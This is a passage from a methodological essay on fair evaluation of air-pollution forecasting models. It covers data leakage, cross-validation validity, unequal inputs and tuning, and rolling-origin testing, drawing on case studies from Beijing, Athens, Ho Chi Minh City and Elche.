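Duplicates explain only part of that gap. In a random 80/20 split, a test city-day with one duplicate has an 80% chance of having it in the training set. With three duplicates, the chance that at least one is there is 99%. But the random split also puts the days before and after each test day into training. It also removes the change between years, since the model no longer has to forecast 2025 from 2022 and 2023 data. Islam and colleagues do not report the size of the random training set, so the model may also have had more training data.

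A few more runs would separate these causes. The researchers could first keep duplicate cities on the same side of the random split, then keep whole dates together, then whole months, and finally test on the future year. Each step would remove one source of leakage, and the rise in error would show how much that source had contributed. They could also score persistence on every version. Persistence isn't trained, so any change in its error would come from the test days being harder or easier to predict.

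Hashing catches only exact copies, so two series that differ only by rounding would pass the check. Comparing the hour-to-hour changes at each pair of stations would reveal these near-copies. The 61 distinct series do seem closely related. When Islam and colleagues left whole groups of cities out of training, the 2025 error rose only from 9.76 to 10.22, and to 10.66 when they left out an entire region. With one cut-off date for all stations, duplicates can no longer leak future values into training, but they still make a study appear to have more independent evidence than it does.

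### Repeated looks at the test period

A researcher can split the record perfectly and still leak information by checking the test error repeatedly. Suppose someone tries 20 versions of a network that are all equally good, and luck moves each one's test error by about 2% either way. The best of the 20 will look almost 4% better than it is, and if the paper reports only that version, readers will see an advantage that disappears on new data.

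Neural networks offer more chances to use test data for model selection than classical models do. Training a network takes many passes over the data, and its test error rises and falls from one pass to the next. Stopping at the pass with the lowest test error means using the test data to choose among dozens of models, whereas automatically fitting an ARIMA produces only one model to test.

The usual protection is to make every choice using the validation period. Islam and colleagues tried warning thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 on their validation year, 2024, and fixed the best one before they turned to 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan note that forecasting competitions go further, because only the organisers can see the test data. Nothing stops a researcher working alone with a public file from looking at the test data, and on much-used files such as Beijing's, earlier researchers' use of the test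 year also weakens the protection. Only new data from the same station can fully solve that second problem.

### Pretraining data that contain the test series

The developer of a pretrained model collects its training data, so a user cannot keep test data out of it by splitting the local record by date. If the training data included the test series, the model may have learned the test values, and its forecasts are not zero-shot in any useful sense.

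Partial overlap can matter too. Training on a neighbouring station over the same months would expose the model to the same smog episodes. Training on earlier years of the test station is less serious, since a local model gets those as well, but it still undermines any claim about how the model performs at new stations. The overlap Bharadwaj and colleagues found when they checked Air Quality Arena was of this milder kind, with different dates from the test data.

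The KDD Cup 2018 air-quality series are an obvious candidate for overlap with a pretrained model's training data, because a public archive distributes them and any developer gathering time series in bulk could have picked them up. Their presence in the archive does not prove that a particular model trained on them, so someone has to check the developer's list of training data for each version of the model. Until then, the model's score on KDD Cup 2018 should not count as zero-shot, and comparing it with networks trained only on the earlier part of the series may be unfair to the networks.

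A safer test uses readings taken after the model's release, which its developers could not have included in the training data. Collecting a year of test data this way takes a year. Where that is impractical, a researcher can compare the model's lead over a local baseline before and after the release date. If the lead shrinks sharply after release, that would suggest the model had memorised earlier readings, although a change in the weather or in emissions could have the same effect.

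### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) proved in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that standard K-fold cross-validation can be valid for forecasting models. This is a serious objection to treating every random or out-of-order split as a mistake. K-fold cross-validation also uses the data better than a single chronological split because every observation serves for both training and testing, which helps when a new station has only a short record.

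The proof covers purely autoregressive models, which forecast a series using only a fixed number of its own past values, and it requires the models' errors to be uncorrelated. If a model forecasting one step ahead has captured all the predictable pattern in the past values, its remaining errors are fresh noise in each hour. Knowing the noise at 3 p.m. then doesn't help predict the noise at 2 p.m., so a neighbouring row in the training set gives no unfair advantage. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking this condition with the Ljung-Box test, which looks for correlation over time in a model's errors. Correlated errors mean that the model has missed some of the pattern, and cross-validation will then make it look better than it is.

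Pollution benchmarks often fail these conditions. Most include wind, humidity or other pollutants as inputs, so their models are not purely autoregressive. Some models, such as exponential smoothing and many recurrent networks, process the series in order and cannot handle the gaps that random folds leave. Comparisons also deliberately include weak models, which are the most likely to leave correlated errors. Cross-validation would overstate the accuracy of these models more than that of stronger ones, distorting the ranking.

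Longer horizons break the condition even for a perfect model. Two 24-hour forecasts made an hour apart share 23 hours of noise that neither could foresee. In the artificial series used above, the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{r\,(1-r^{2(h-1)})}{1-r^{2h}}=0.94\qquad\text{for } r=0.95,\ h=24$$

A flexible model trained on one of these forecasts has therefore already been fitted to most of the error in the other. Leaving a gap of at least a day between training and test blocks removes this particular overlap.

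This result may need qualifying. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that cross-validation on time series is still biased in general, even when the errors average zero regardless of what came before them. Lusompa describes this as a finite-sample bias, so it may matter less for an hourly record of several years than for a short economic series.

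Cross-validation estimates how well a model does on other hours from the same period, but an agency wants to know how it will do next year, after new traffic rules or a change of heating fuel. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*, an empirical comparison of ways to estimate a model's error, found that cross-validation in unshuffled blocks suits series whose behaviour stays constant. For series that change, training on earlier data and testing on later data, repeated over several periods, gave the most accurate estimates. Most pollution records are in the second group because they have strong seasons and often a trend.

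Researchers can still use cross-validation within the training years to choose settings such as the number of lags or the size of a tree, preferably with the data split into blocks with gaps between them. A mistake at that stage may lead to poor settings, but it cannot inflate the final score as long as the test year is left out of the cross-validation.

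## Giving every model the same information and the same tuning

A comparison without leakage can still be unfair. One model may get inputs that another lacks, or receive new readings during the test when another does not. Or the researcher may tune one model carefully and run the others on default settings. Readers can easily mistake the resulting gap in accuracy for a difference between kinds of model.

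### ARIMA forecasts from a single origin

In Bangkok, Whasphuttisit and Jitsakul at first made ARIMA forecast many steps ahead while their networks forecast one hour at a time. This mistake is easy to make because ARIMA software usually has a command that forecasts the next $n$ values, and a researcher can use it to forecast all 8,760 hours of a test year at once. The ARIMA model then has no readings newer than the last hour of training, while an LSTM's input window moves through the test year and includes the latest reading before every forecast.

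Suppose a fitted ARIMA model has a long-run mean of 40 µg/m³ and one autoregressive coefficient of 0.8, so that

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = 40 + 0.8\,(y_t - 40)$$

The last training reading is 60. The table shows the model's forecasts for the next five hours, with and without the new readings, alongside persistence forecasts.

| Hour | Observed | ARIMA, one origin | ARIMA, updated hourly | Persistence, updated hourly |
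|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 56.0 | 56 | 60 |
| 2 | 75 | 52.8 | 60 | 65 |
| 3 | 70 | 50.2 | 68 | 75 |
| 4 | 60 | 48.2 | 64 | 70 |
| 5 | 45 | 46.6 | 56 | 60 |
| MAE | | 12.9 | 8.2 | 9.0 |

Both ARIMA columns use the same coefficients. With hourly updates the model beats persistence, but from a single origin it does much worse. An LSTM that had learned only to repeat the last reading would seem to beat the single-origin ARIMA by 30%.

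The handicap grows over a longer test. Since 0.8²⁴ is about 0.005, after 24 hours the single-origin forecast stays within 0.1 of the mean for the rest of the year, and is no better than always forecasting the mean. In the artificial series from the discussion of persistence, the best one-hour forecast had an RMSE 69% lower than that of the mean forecast. An ARIMA model with differencing can do even worse because it has no mean to return to, so if training ends on a smoggy evening, it may forecast smog for the whole year.

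The remedy is to estimate the parameters on the training data and then forecast each test value from all the readings before it, as recommended in *One-step forecasts on test data*, a section of a textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos. This is still fair because the test readings never influence the parameters. In *Out-of-sample one-step forecasts* (2013), a post on his blog Hyndsight, Hyndman shows that this takes one extra line of code. He also remarks that people trained in machine learning do this much more often than statisticians, so a statistician's usual habits can handicap ARIMA in a comparison with networks. For longer horizons, the documentation of the Python library statsmodels explains how to move the forecast origin through the test period.

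Whether to refit the parameters as well is a separate choice. Hyndsight's *Variations on rolling forecasts* gives code for both versions.

### Unequal inputs in Shanghai and Ho Chi Minh City

Lin, in *Deep Learning Method for Urban Air Pollution Prediction* (2026), compared ARIMA with an LSTM on daily data from Shanghai for 2014 to October 2025. The LSTM's mean squared error was 56% lower (39.99 against 91.38) and its mean absolute error 31% lower (5.01 against 7.31). Lin attributes this to the LSTM's ability to learn nonlinear relations. But ARIMA received only past PM2.5, while the LSTM also received PM10, ozone, nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide. Running an LSTM on past PM2.5 alone and a linear model on all six pollutants would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the extra inputs.

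Lin does not state whether ARIMA received new readings during the test. ARIMA's R² of 0.94 rules out a single forecast over a long test period, because such a forecast would score around zero. But the score is suspiciously high for daily data. In the artificial series used earlier, an R² of 0.94 requires a correlation of 0.97 between consecutive days, compared with about 0.83 for the Los Angeles index. Lin smoothed outliers before fitting, which may have made the series easier to forecast.

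The units are also doubtful. Lin gives a mean of 97 µg/m³ for PM2.5 and 44 for PM10, which is impossible for concentrations because PM10 includes PM2.5. The columns are probably air quality indices, which put each pollutant on its own scale.

The unequal treatment of models in the Ho Chi Minh City study is harder to see, because every model received only past PM2.5. In *Statistical and Machine Learning Approaches for Estimating Pollution of Fine Particulate Matter*, Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues (2024) forecast PM2.5 one hour ahead at the US consulate. They tested on 2021 after training on the previous three years, and on 2022 after training on the previous four. The errors are RMSEs in µg/m³.

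| Model | Past hours used | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Up to 5 lags | 8.82 | 8.55 |
| Linear regression | 24 | 8.15 | 8.29 |
| Random forest | 24 | 8.17 | 8.20 |
| LSTM | 24 | 8.11 | 8.27 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 24 | 8.09 | 8.28 |
| Convolutional network with bidirectional LSTM | 24 | 8.08 | 8.21 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the combined network was best and that ARIMA was worst because differencing loses information. They also describe ARIMA and linear regression as less effective with nonlinear patterns. Their results do not fit that explanation well. A linear regression on the past 24 values is in effect an ARIMA model with 24 autoregressive lags and no differencing. It closed about nine-tenths of the gap between ARIMA and the best model in 2021 and three-quarters of it in 2022. The combined network's RMSE was only about 1% below the regression's in both years.

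ARIMA came last mainly because of how the researchers specified it. They limited it to five lags, required the series to be differenced once, and included no term for the daily cycle. ARIMA was tuned more than the networks, because an automatic search chose its settings while theirs were fixed. But the search could not add a daily term because its range didn't include one.

### True future values

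A model with weather inputs needs weather values for the hours it is forecasting. *Forecasting with regression*, from the same textbook, distinguishes ex-ante forecasts, which use only information available in advance, from ex-post forecasts, which use input values that became known later. A perfect-prognosis evaluation tests ex-post forecasts. It can help find the source of an error, because if a model misses a smog episode even with the true weather, a better weather forecast would not have helped. But the evaluation's score does not measure forecasting accuracy.

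Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AirMPA*, measured how much pollution forecasts improve when a model receives the actual weather instead of a weather forecast. AirMPA is a neural network that forecasts 13 pollutants worldwide in 12-hour steps and takes its weather data from an outside source. The researchers ran the same trained model with forecasts from a weather model called FuXi and with ERA5, a reconstruction of the actual weather from observations. They compared both runs with the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), a European physical forecasting system that has to forecast its own weather. The figures are average reductions in RMSE.

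| Days ahead | True instead of forecast weather | Lead over CAMS, forecast weather | Lead over CAMS, true weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 17.7% | 24.9% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 17.8% | 31.2% |

Using true weather instead of forecast weather would have made AirMPA's lead over CAMS at five days look about three-quarters larger. Wang and colleagues avoid this by basing their main claims on the run with forecast weather and labelling the run with true weather as an offline reference.

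The effect was small one day ahead, which suggests that perfect prognosis for weather does limited harm in day-ahead comparisons. But these results are averages over a global grid, and the effect may be larger at a single station, where a wind change that arrives three hours late can ruin a forecast. Wang and colleagues also trained AirMPA on ERA5, so some of the gap may come from a mismatch between training and use.

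Giving a model the measured future values of other pollutants improves its forecast far more than giving it the measured future weather. Carbon monoxide and PM2.5 often come from the same sources, and the same still air traps both, so tomorrow afternoon's carbon monoxide reading reveals much of the PM2.5 level the model is supposed to forecast.

### Two tests on the same Beijing data

A team in Lahore tested forecasts of Beijing's PM2.5 twice and got opposite results for Prophet and SARIMAX. In *Beyond the Hype*, Gondal, Qudous and Farhan (2025) tested five models on the final seven days of hourly data from December 2020 to June 2025. NeuralProphet adds terms for recent values to Prophet's trend and cycles. Each model had the true values of PM10, carbon monoxide, nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide for the hours it was forecasting.

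| Model | MAE (µg/m³) | RMSE (µg/m³) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 4.3 | 5.4 | 0.94 |
| NeuralProphet | 14.6 | 17.8 | 0.38 |
| SARIMAX | 17.1 | 18.0 | 0.41 |
| LightGBM | 33.4 | 38.0 | −1.63 |
| LSTM | 38.8 | 40.0 | −2.49 |

Gondal and colleagues concluded that simple, interpretable models such as Prophet can compete with complex ones. Their result is weaker support for simple models than it looks, because the test was closer to converting one particle measurement into another than to forecasting. In the team's later analysis of the training data, PM2.5 and PM10 in the same hour had a correlation of 0.992. A straight line through PM10 alone would explain 98% of the variance and leave an RMSE of about 29 µg/m³. Prophet, with five inputs and its trend and cycles, had a training RMSE of 24.6 µg/m³.

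The test week was also unusually easy. Prophet's MAE was 4.3 that week but 14.4 on the training data. The study gives no score for persistence, so readers can't tell how much of the low error came from a quiet week.

The learned models were almost certainly broken, so their scores are not evidence against boosted trees or LSTMs. A constant forecast of the week's mean would have had an RMSE of about 22, far below the LSTM's 40.0. The LSTM's MAE was nearly equal to its RMSE, which again points to a constant offset. When the target was PM10, LightGBM had an MAE of 144 and an R² of −37.30, even though its inputs included same-hour PM2.5.

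SARIMAX had an offset too. If its errors all had the same sign, as their similar sizes suggest, subtracting a constant would have cut its RMSE from 18.0 to about 5.6, almost the same as Prophet's. Nobody could have known that constant before the week began, but Prophet may have led only because its forecasts were closer to the average level of that one week.

Gondal, Qudous and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality*, designed a much better test. They dropped the LSTM and LightGBM, forecast 168 hours from each of 23 weekly origins between January and June 2025, and scored every model on the same 3,624 hours. The main inputs were true future values of the four gases, without PM10.

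They ran each model in several ways. Weekly refitting estimated the parameters again at every origin. The frozen versions kept their original parameters, and a corrected version added a running estimate of recent bias to the frozen forecasts. If $\bar{e}_w$ is the frozen model's average error in week $w$, the correction for the following week is

$$b_{w+1} = 0.3\,\bar{e}_w + 0.7\,b_w$$

They also ran the frozen models with no inputs besides past PM2.5 and the calendar, and with nine inputs: the four gases, ozone, ammonia, temperature, dew point and PM10. The table gives MAEs in µg/m³.

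| Version | SARIMAX | Prophet | NeuralProphet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four gases, refitted weekly | 30.43 | 38.72 | 41.95 |
| Four gases, frozen | 30.48 | 43.93 | 53.39 |
| Four gases, frozen with correction | 29.94 | 37.69 | 37.62 |
| No future inputs, frozen | 115.24 | 134.07 | 119.50 |
| Nine inputs, frozen | Did not converge | 15.87 | 22.35 |

Over the same hours, repeating the last value before each origin gave an MAE of 125.74, and repeating the previous day's cycle gave 121.52.

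The inputs made much more difference than the choice of model. Among the frozen models given four gases as inputs, the best had an error 43% below the worst. Removing the gases from the best model, SARIMAX, nearly quadrupled its error, leaving it only 5% below the error from repeating the previous day. Prophet without the gases did worse than both naive forecasts. None of these models had much skill over a full week without true future values.

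A researcher could reverse the ranking by giving the models different inputs. When both models used four gases as inputs, frozen SARIMAX had an error 31% lower than frozen Prophet's. If Prophet had nine inputs and SARIMAX still had four, Prophet's error would be 48% lower than SARIMAX's.

The update rule also affected the comparison. Refitting barely changed SARIMAX's results, because even the frozen version used the latest readings at each forecast origin. Prophet doesn't use recent readings when it makes a forecast, so it adjusted to changes in the general level mainly through refitting. The bias correction made the same adjustment with almost no computation. Prophet's error was 9.5 µg/m³ lower than NeuralProphet's when both were frozen and 3.2 µg/m³ lower when both were refitted, and the two tied with the correction. The NeuralProphet figures come from one of three training seeds, and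 with another seed frozen NeuralProphet beat frozen Prophet.

The first ranking did not carry over to a longer test on data from the same sources. The two tests do not show why, because the number of test weeks, the inputs and the settings all changed together. Prophet had no daily cycle in 2025 but had one in 2026, and NeuralProphet's history went from 7 hours to 168. The one-week test also seems to fall just after the 23-week test, so they share almost no hours.

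The pair doesn't establish that SARIMAX is better than Prophet either. SARIMAX led with four gases as inputs, but its fitting procedure failed to converge with nine inputs, so its performance with them is unknown. Prophet's drop from 43.93 to 15.87 can't be attributed to PM10 alone, because four other inputs were added at the same time. PM10's correlation of 0.992 makes it the likely cause, which could be tested by running Prophet with only the four gases and PM10. Running the 2025 settings and inputs on the 23 weeks would show whether Prophet's original win depended on the week chosen.

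### Faults in the Beijing data

Gondal and colleagues list the problems with their data, some of which also affect the 2025 result. The pollutant values are estimates for a point in central Beijing, not station readings. They come from OpenWeather, a commercial service that blends measurements with model output. The record has 744 missing hours in 21 gaps, although the 2025 paper reported none. Four values of −9999 had remained in the inputs as if they were concentrations.

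The download program identified pollutants by their position in the service's response, not by name. The researchers did not keep the original responses, so they cannot verify that each column holds the pollutant named in its heading. The file also starts two days before the stated start date of the service's historical data.

The concentrations look wrong. PM2.5 averages 217.5 µg/m³ over the training period, November 2020 to January 2025, with a maximum of 1,826. According to the Beijing Municipal Ecology and Environment Bureau's *2024 Report on the State of the Ecology and Environment in Beijing* (2025), the annual mean in 2024 was 30.5 µg/m³ for the city and about 34 in the two central districts. By 2024 the city had met the national limit of 35 for four years running, which covers nearly the whole training period, so the file's mean is more than six times the official level. Even in 2013,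 before the reductions, the official mean was about 89.

The test period has the same problem. Values in the file average 155 µg/m³ for January to June 2025, while the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Records Blue Skies on 95.3% of Days in 2025* (2026) reports an average of 27.0 µg/m³ for the whole year. Winter pollution cannot explain a gap of that size. Either the service greatly overestimates Beijing's pollution or a column is mislabelled.

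These faults weaken any claim about forecasting Beijing's air, but they matter less for the lesson about unequal inputs because all the models used the same file. The effect may still differ in size with measured data. If one computer model produced both the gas and particle values, they may follow each other more closely than real measurements do, and knowing the future gas values would then help more than it would at a real station.

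### Tuning only the favoured model

Ovaliadis, Mitropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting PM2.5 Concentrations with Machine Learning*, compared five models' forecasts of the next hour's PM2.5 in a suburb of Athens. They used data from September and October 2025 and tested on the last fifth, about 12 days. They tuned the convolutional LSTM by searching over the number and size of its filters, the number of LSTM units and the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random in training), but used fixed settings for the trees and the plain LSTM.

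| Model | Settings | RMSE (µg/m³) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional LSTM | Searched | 2.32 | 482 |
| Random forest on LSTM outputs | Combines untuned models | 2.59 | 161 |
| Random forest | Fixed | 2.83 | 8 |
| Plain LSTM | Fixed | 2.88 | 236 |
| Boosted trees | Fixed | 2.90 | 0.9 |

Ovaliadis and colleagues argue that tree models are fairly insensitive to their settings, whereas the convolutional LSTM is complex and needs tuning. That is a reasonable case for giving the network more trials, but not for giving the trees none. In the time it took to train the convolutional LSTM, they could have trained the boosted trees about 530 times. The argument also does not apply to the plain LSTM, which is a network too. The convolutional LSTM's RMSE was 20% lower than the plain LSTM's, but we can't tell how much of that came from the convolution layers and how much from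 tuning.

Unequal tuning is common outside pollution research too. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) lists it first among five flaws in published comparisons, and notes that papers have custom-tuned the models they introduce but run competitors on default or unspecified settings.

*CometNet* (2025) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. It compares a new network, also called CometNet, with three existing ones at several widths. A network's width is the number of values it uses to represent each input. The table shows mean squared errors.

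| Model | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometNet | 0.396 | 0.391 | 0.394 | 0.393 |
| TimeMixer++ | 0.628 | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.474 |
| iTransformer | 0.720 | 0.663 | 0.601 | 0.631 |
| PatchMLP | 0.870 | 0.709 | 0.657 | 0.591 |

CometNet has the lowest error at every width, but by how much depends on how the other models are tuned. At a width of 128, its error is 37% lower than the next-best model's. When each model uses its best width, the gap falls to 18%. PatchMLP and TimeMixer++ both did best at the largest width tried, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap further.

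Simple models can also gain from tuning. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting with known future inputs, reports that adding features and lags to basic regression models raised their skill scores by 7 to 9 points. This did not change its conclusions, and the gains are somewhat inflated because the selection used the test set. The default settings for boosted trees may be far from the best ones. In *Actor-Enriched Time Series Forecasting of Process Performance* (2025), which concerns business processes, the best XGBoost models used 1,000 to 3,000 trees and a learning rate of 0.05 to 0.1, while the defaults are 100 trees and 0.3. With the defaults, the extra inputs the study tested often seemed to bring no benefit.

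Tuning sometimes makes little difference. *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025) compares pretrained models with a locally trained network at filling gaps in time series. Tuning the network improved it only slightly, and the pretrained models' errors were still 26% lower on average across 11 datasets. So a pretrained model that beats an untuned local network may still beat it after tuning, but a researcher has to tune the network to find out.

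### Are equal search budgets fair?

The obvious rule is to give every model the same number of tuning trials, though supporters of complex models can object that this favours models with few settings. Twenty trials cover more than a quarter of a SARIMA search with 72 sensible combinations, but less than 3% of the 729 combinations for a network with six settings and three values for each.

Random search makes this less of a problem than it seems. If a fraction $q$ of all combinations counts as good, the chance that at least one of $n$ random trials is good is

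$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

Random search has a 64% chance of trying at least one of the best 5% of combinations in 20 trials, and a 95% chance in 60, however many settings the model has. But models differ in how much their error grows when the search misses their best settings. A random forest may do almost equally well across most of its range. TimeMixer++ is much more sensitive. In the CometNet exercise, its error ranged from 0.474 to 0.726 depending on the learning rate alone. The objection is therefore partly right. Twenty trials are probably enough to get close to a random forest's best performance, but they may not be enough for a sensitive network.

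Equal computing time has the opposite bias. In Athens, it would have allowed hundreds of trials of the boosted trees for each trial of the convolutional LSTM. Neither rule accounts for the researcher's own work, such as choosing lags and rolling averages for the trees, which can matter as much as the automatic search.

It is better to report results at several tuning budgets, such as 1, 5, 20 and 60 trials, choosing the settings on validation data each time. If the tree-based models lead at every budget, the choice of budget doesn't explain their lead. If the neural network overtakes them only at 60 trials, the paper should report that, because both results are useful. An agency with one analyst may reasonably prefer the model that works after five trials, while a national weather service has the resources for the longer search.

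Researchers should also publish the range of settings they searched. In the Ho Chi Minh City study, giving ARIMA as many trials as the other models would not have helped if its range still excluded a daily cycle. When the best value lies at the edge of the range, as it did for two of the models compared with CometNet, researchers should extend the search beyond that edge.

### Rules for equal information

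A short input table would have exposed most of the problems described above. For a forecast made at midnight for the following day, it might look like this:

| Input | Known at midnight? | Use |
|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 and other pollutants up to the last published hour | Yes | All models that accept them |
| Tomorrow's hours, weekday and holidays | Yes | All models that accept them |
| Weather forecast issued that evening | Yes | All models that accept it |
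| Tomorrow's measured weather | No | Separate perfect-prognosis test only |
| Tomorrow's measured PM10 or gases | No | Separate perfect-prognosis test only |

The published version needs a table with a column for each model, showing which inputs it actually received and how often it received new readings. Some models, such as plain ARIMA and PatchTST, cannot use weather inputs. Researchers can therefore run two comparisons, one in which every model gets only past PM2.5 and another in which each model gets every input it can use. The first tests how well the models use the same history, while the second compares them as an agency could run them, where being able to use a weather forecast is a real advantage.

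The weather forecasts have to come from an archive of forecasts as they were issued. An archive that joins the first few hours of successive forecasts is unsuitable, because its value for 3 p.m. tomorrow may come from a forecast not issued until noon tomorrow. If the archive is long enough, the models should train on forecasts too, so that they can learn how much weight to give them. However, weather services upgrade their systems, so a model trained on older forecasts may be tested on more accurate ones. If no suitable archive exists, the researcher can leave future weather out for every model, or report a perfect-prognosis score and label it as one.

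Before ranking the models, researchers should check for broken baselines on the validation period, so that repairs don't use the test data. Persistence is a special case of ARIMA, so an ARIMA model that does much worse than persistence one hour ahead probably has a fault in its fitting or updating. Boosted trees that have the last reading among their inputs should also be at least nearly as accurate as persistence at that horizon. A constant offset, like the LSTM's in the one-week Beijing test, often comes from a mistake in converting scaled forecasts back to concentrations.

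Researchers tend to look for mistakes when a result disappoints them. If they fix only the models they hoped would win, they make the comparison unfair in a new way. They should check the favoured model as carefully as the others, and a surprisingly low error as carefully as a high one.

If a fault cannot be repaired, it is better to leave the model unranked than to publish a meaningless score. Gondal and colleagues left SARIMAX unranked when it failed to converge on nine inputs. But a model can also score badly when it is working correctly. Prophet without future inputs did worse than persistence in the 23-week test at least partly because its forecasts do not use the latest readings. This is a weakness of Prophet for this task, and a fair comparison should show it.

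## How many test periods a ranking needs, and when a difference is more than chance

The ranking of two models can reverse when they are tested on a different year, even if they have the same inputs, the same tuning and a leak-free test. One may do better in a winter with few smog episodes, and the other in a dusty spring. Confidence in a ranking should therefore depend on how many separate periods the test covers and whether chance in those periods could have produced the gap between the models.

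### One test period or many

With a single split, such as training on 2020 to 2023 and testing on 2024, a model may rank first because of the weather in 2024. The researcher also chooses the split date, and someone who has tried several dates can report the one that favours a new model.

Rolling-origin evaluation spreads the test over more of the record. With the same five years and monthly refitting, the steps are:

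1. Train on 2020 and 2021.
2. Forecast from every day of January 2022, giving the model each new reading as it arrives but leaving its parameters alone.
3. Add January to the training data, refit the model and forecast from every day of February.
4. Repeat until December 2024, which gives 36 test months instead of 12.

Tashman (2000) reviewed out-of-sample forecast tests and concluded that rolling origins, refitted coefficients and several test periods make the test of a single series more efficient and reliable.

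The steps above use an expanding training window, which keeps every smog episode the station has recorded. A sliding, or rolling, window eventually drops readings from before a change of bus fleet or heating fuel. The window should cover at least a year, or the model will have no examples of the season it is about to forecast.

Moving the forecast origin without refitting adds almost no computing time, because the model only makes more forecasts. At the training times measured in Athens, refitting daily for a year would take about 49 hours for the convolutional LSTM and five and a half minutes for the boosted trees. Refitting monthly would cut the LSTM's total to 96 minutes. Those models were trained on less than two months of data, so refitting on a longer record would take more time. The test should refit every model on the same schedule, the one the agency would use in practice.

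For series whose behaviour changes, *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* favoured testing over several periods. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 11 ways of estimating a model's error on 62 half-hourly, hourly and daily series. They made each estimate from the first 70% of a series and checked it against the model's actual error on the remaining 30%. Ten test periods at random dates, each following its own training period, gave the best estimates on average. A single held-out period came close, and both ranked ahead of the expanding-window and sliding-window methods. Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models did nothing to handle trends or other lasting changes, so the results may not carry over to better-built ones.

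*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) distinguishes estimating one model's error from ranking two models. If a year is hard to forecast and raises both models' errors equally, testing on that year alone gives a poor estimate of each model's error but still ranks them correctly. Testing on several periods matters most when the same conditions affect the models' errors differently.

### The Elche study

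*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) used both designs on one record. It compared XGBoost and SARIMA with persistence for forecasting daily PM10 one to seven days ahead in Elche, south-eastern Spain. The record has 2,350 daily values from 2017 to 2024. The mean is 20.1 µg/m³, but Saharan dust raised the maximum to 218.3.

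The single test used an XGBoost model trained on 1,645 days from 2017 to 2022 and tested on 325 days in 2023. In this test, the model beat persistence at all seven horizons, with skill scores between 0.231 and 0.299.

The rolling test started with 2017 to 2019 as training data and moved forward a month at a time through 2020 to 2023, with XGBoost retrained on an expanding window. Forty-seven of the 48 months had enough data. SARIMA kept the structure chosen on the first three years, including its weekly cycle, and received new readings as the test advanced.

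XGBoost's mean skill over the 47 months was −0.192 at one day ahead, close to zero at two to four days, and between 0.067 and 0.137 at five to seven days. SARIMA's mean skill was positive and higher than XGBoost's at every horizon, rising from 0.027 at one day to 0.203 at six.

García Crespi and colleagues conclude that rolling-origin evaluation reverses the ranking. Their results cannot show this, because the paper reports no single-split score for SARIMA, which may also have beaten XGBoost in 2023. XGBoost's lead over persistence one day ahead did change sign, and that change has several possible causes.

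One possible explanation is that the two tests cover different years. If XGBoost's one-day skill averaged 0.25 over the twelve months of 2023, it must have averaged about −0.34 over the other 35 months. In that case, the single test was misleading because 2023 was a favourable year. Reporting the 2023 months of the rolling test separately would show whether this explanation is correct.

XGBoost also had well under half as much training data early in the rolling test as it had for the 2023 test. The station's coverage was above 92% in every year from 2020, so at most about 670 of the 2,350 values can come from 2017 to 2019. SARIMA has only a few parameters and needs less data, so the rolling test favoured it in the early months.

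How the scores are averaged may also matter. García Crespi and colleagues describe the rolling results as means of monthly skill scores, while the 2023 result appears to be one score for the whole year. A skill score has a maximum of 1 but no minimum, so a calm month in which persistence is nearly perfect can dominate the mean. The following table gives an invented example, with errors in µg/m³.

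| Period | Model's RMSE | Persistence's RMSE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm month | 4 | 2 | −1.00 |
| Dusty month | 9 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the two monthly skills | | | −0.38 |
| Both months pooled | 6.96 | 8.60 | 0.19 |

The same forecasts have negative skill by one calculation and positive skill by the other. The pseudocode in the study's appendix pools the errors, which contradicts the main text.

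The pseudocode also lets persistence use the reading from the day the forecast is made, while the model has data only up to the day before. If the code does the same, XGBoost's "one-day" forecast was a two-day forecast. The extra day would hurt accuracy most at the shortest horizon, where XGBoost did worst. García Crespi and colleagues plan to release the code when a journal accepts the paper, and readers could then check this.

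The number of months in which a model wins or loses is stronger evidence than the mean, because a few extreme months cannot dominate it. One day ahead, XGBoost failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months. If the two were equally good and the months independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about three times in a thousand. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a one-day handicap in the code could.

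SARIMA's advantage over XGBoost is also informative, since both models forecast the same months. But García Crespi and colleagues ran no significance test and call their analysis "descriptive rather than inferential". At one day, SARIMA's skill is 0.027, an error reduction of less than 3% relative to persistence. They give no interval for this figure, and it may be due to chance. At six days, SARIMA's skill is 0.203, probably in large part because persistence is a weak reference at that horizon.

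The paper summarises each model by the longest horizon at which its skill is positive. By this measure XGBoost scores seven days in both tests, even though it did worse than persistence at one day in the second, so the summary hides the main finding. The paper also wrongly gives the data coverage as 65.1%, when 2,350 of the 2,920 raw records is 80.5%.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test of whether two sets of forecasts are equally accurate. It starts from the difference between the two models' losses at each time $t$:

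$$d_t = L(e_{A,t}) - L(e_{B,t})$$

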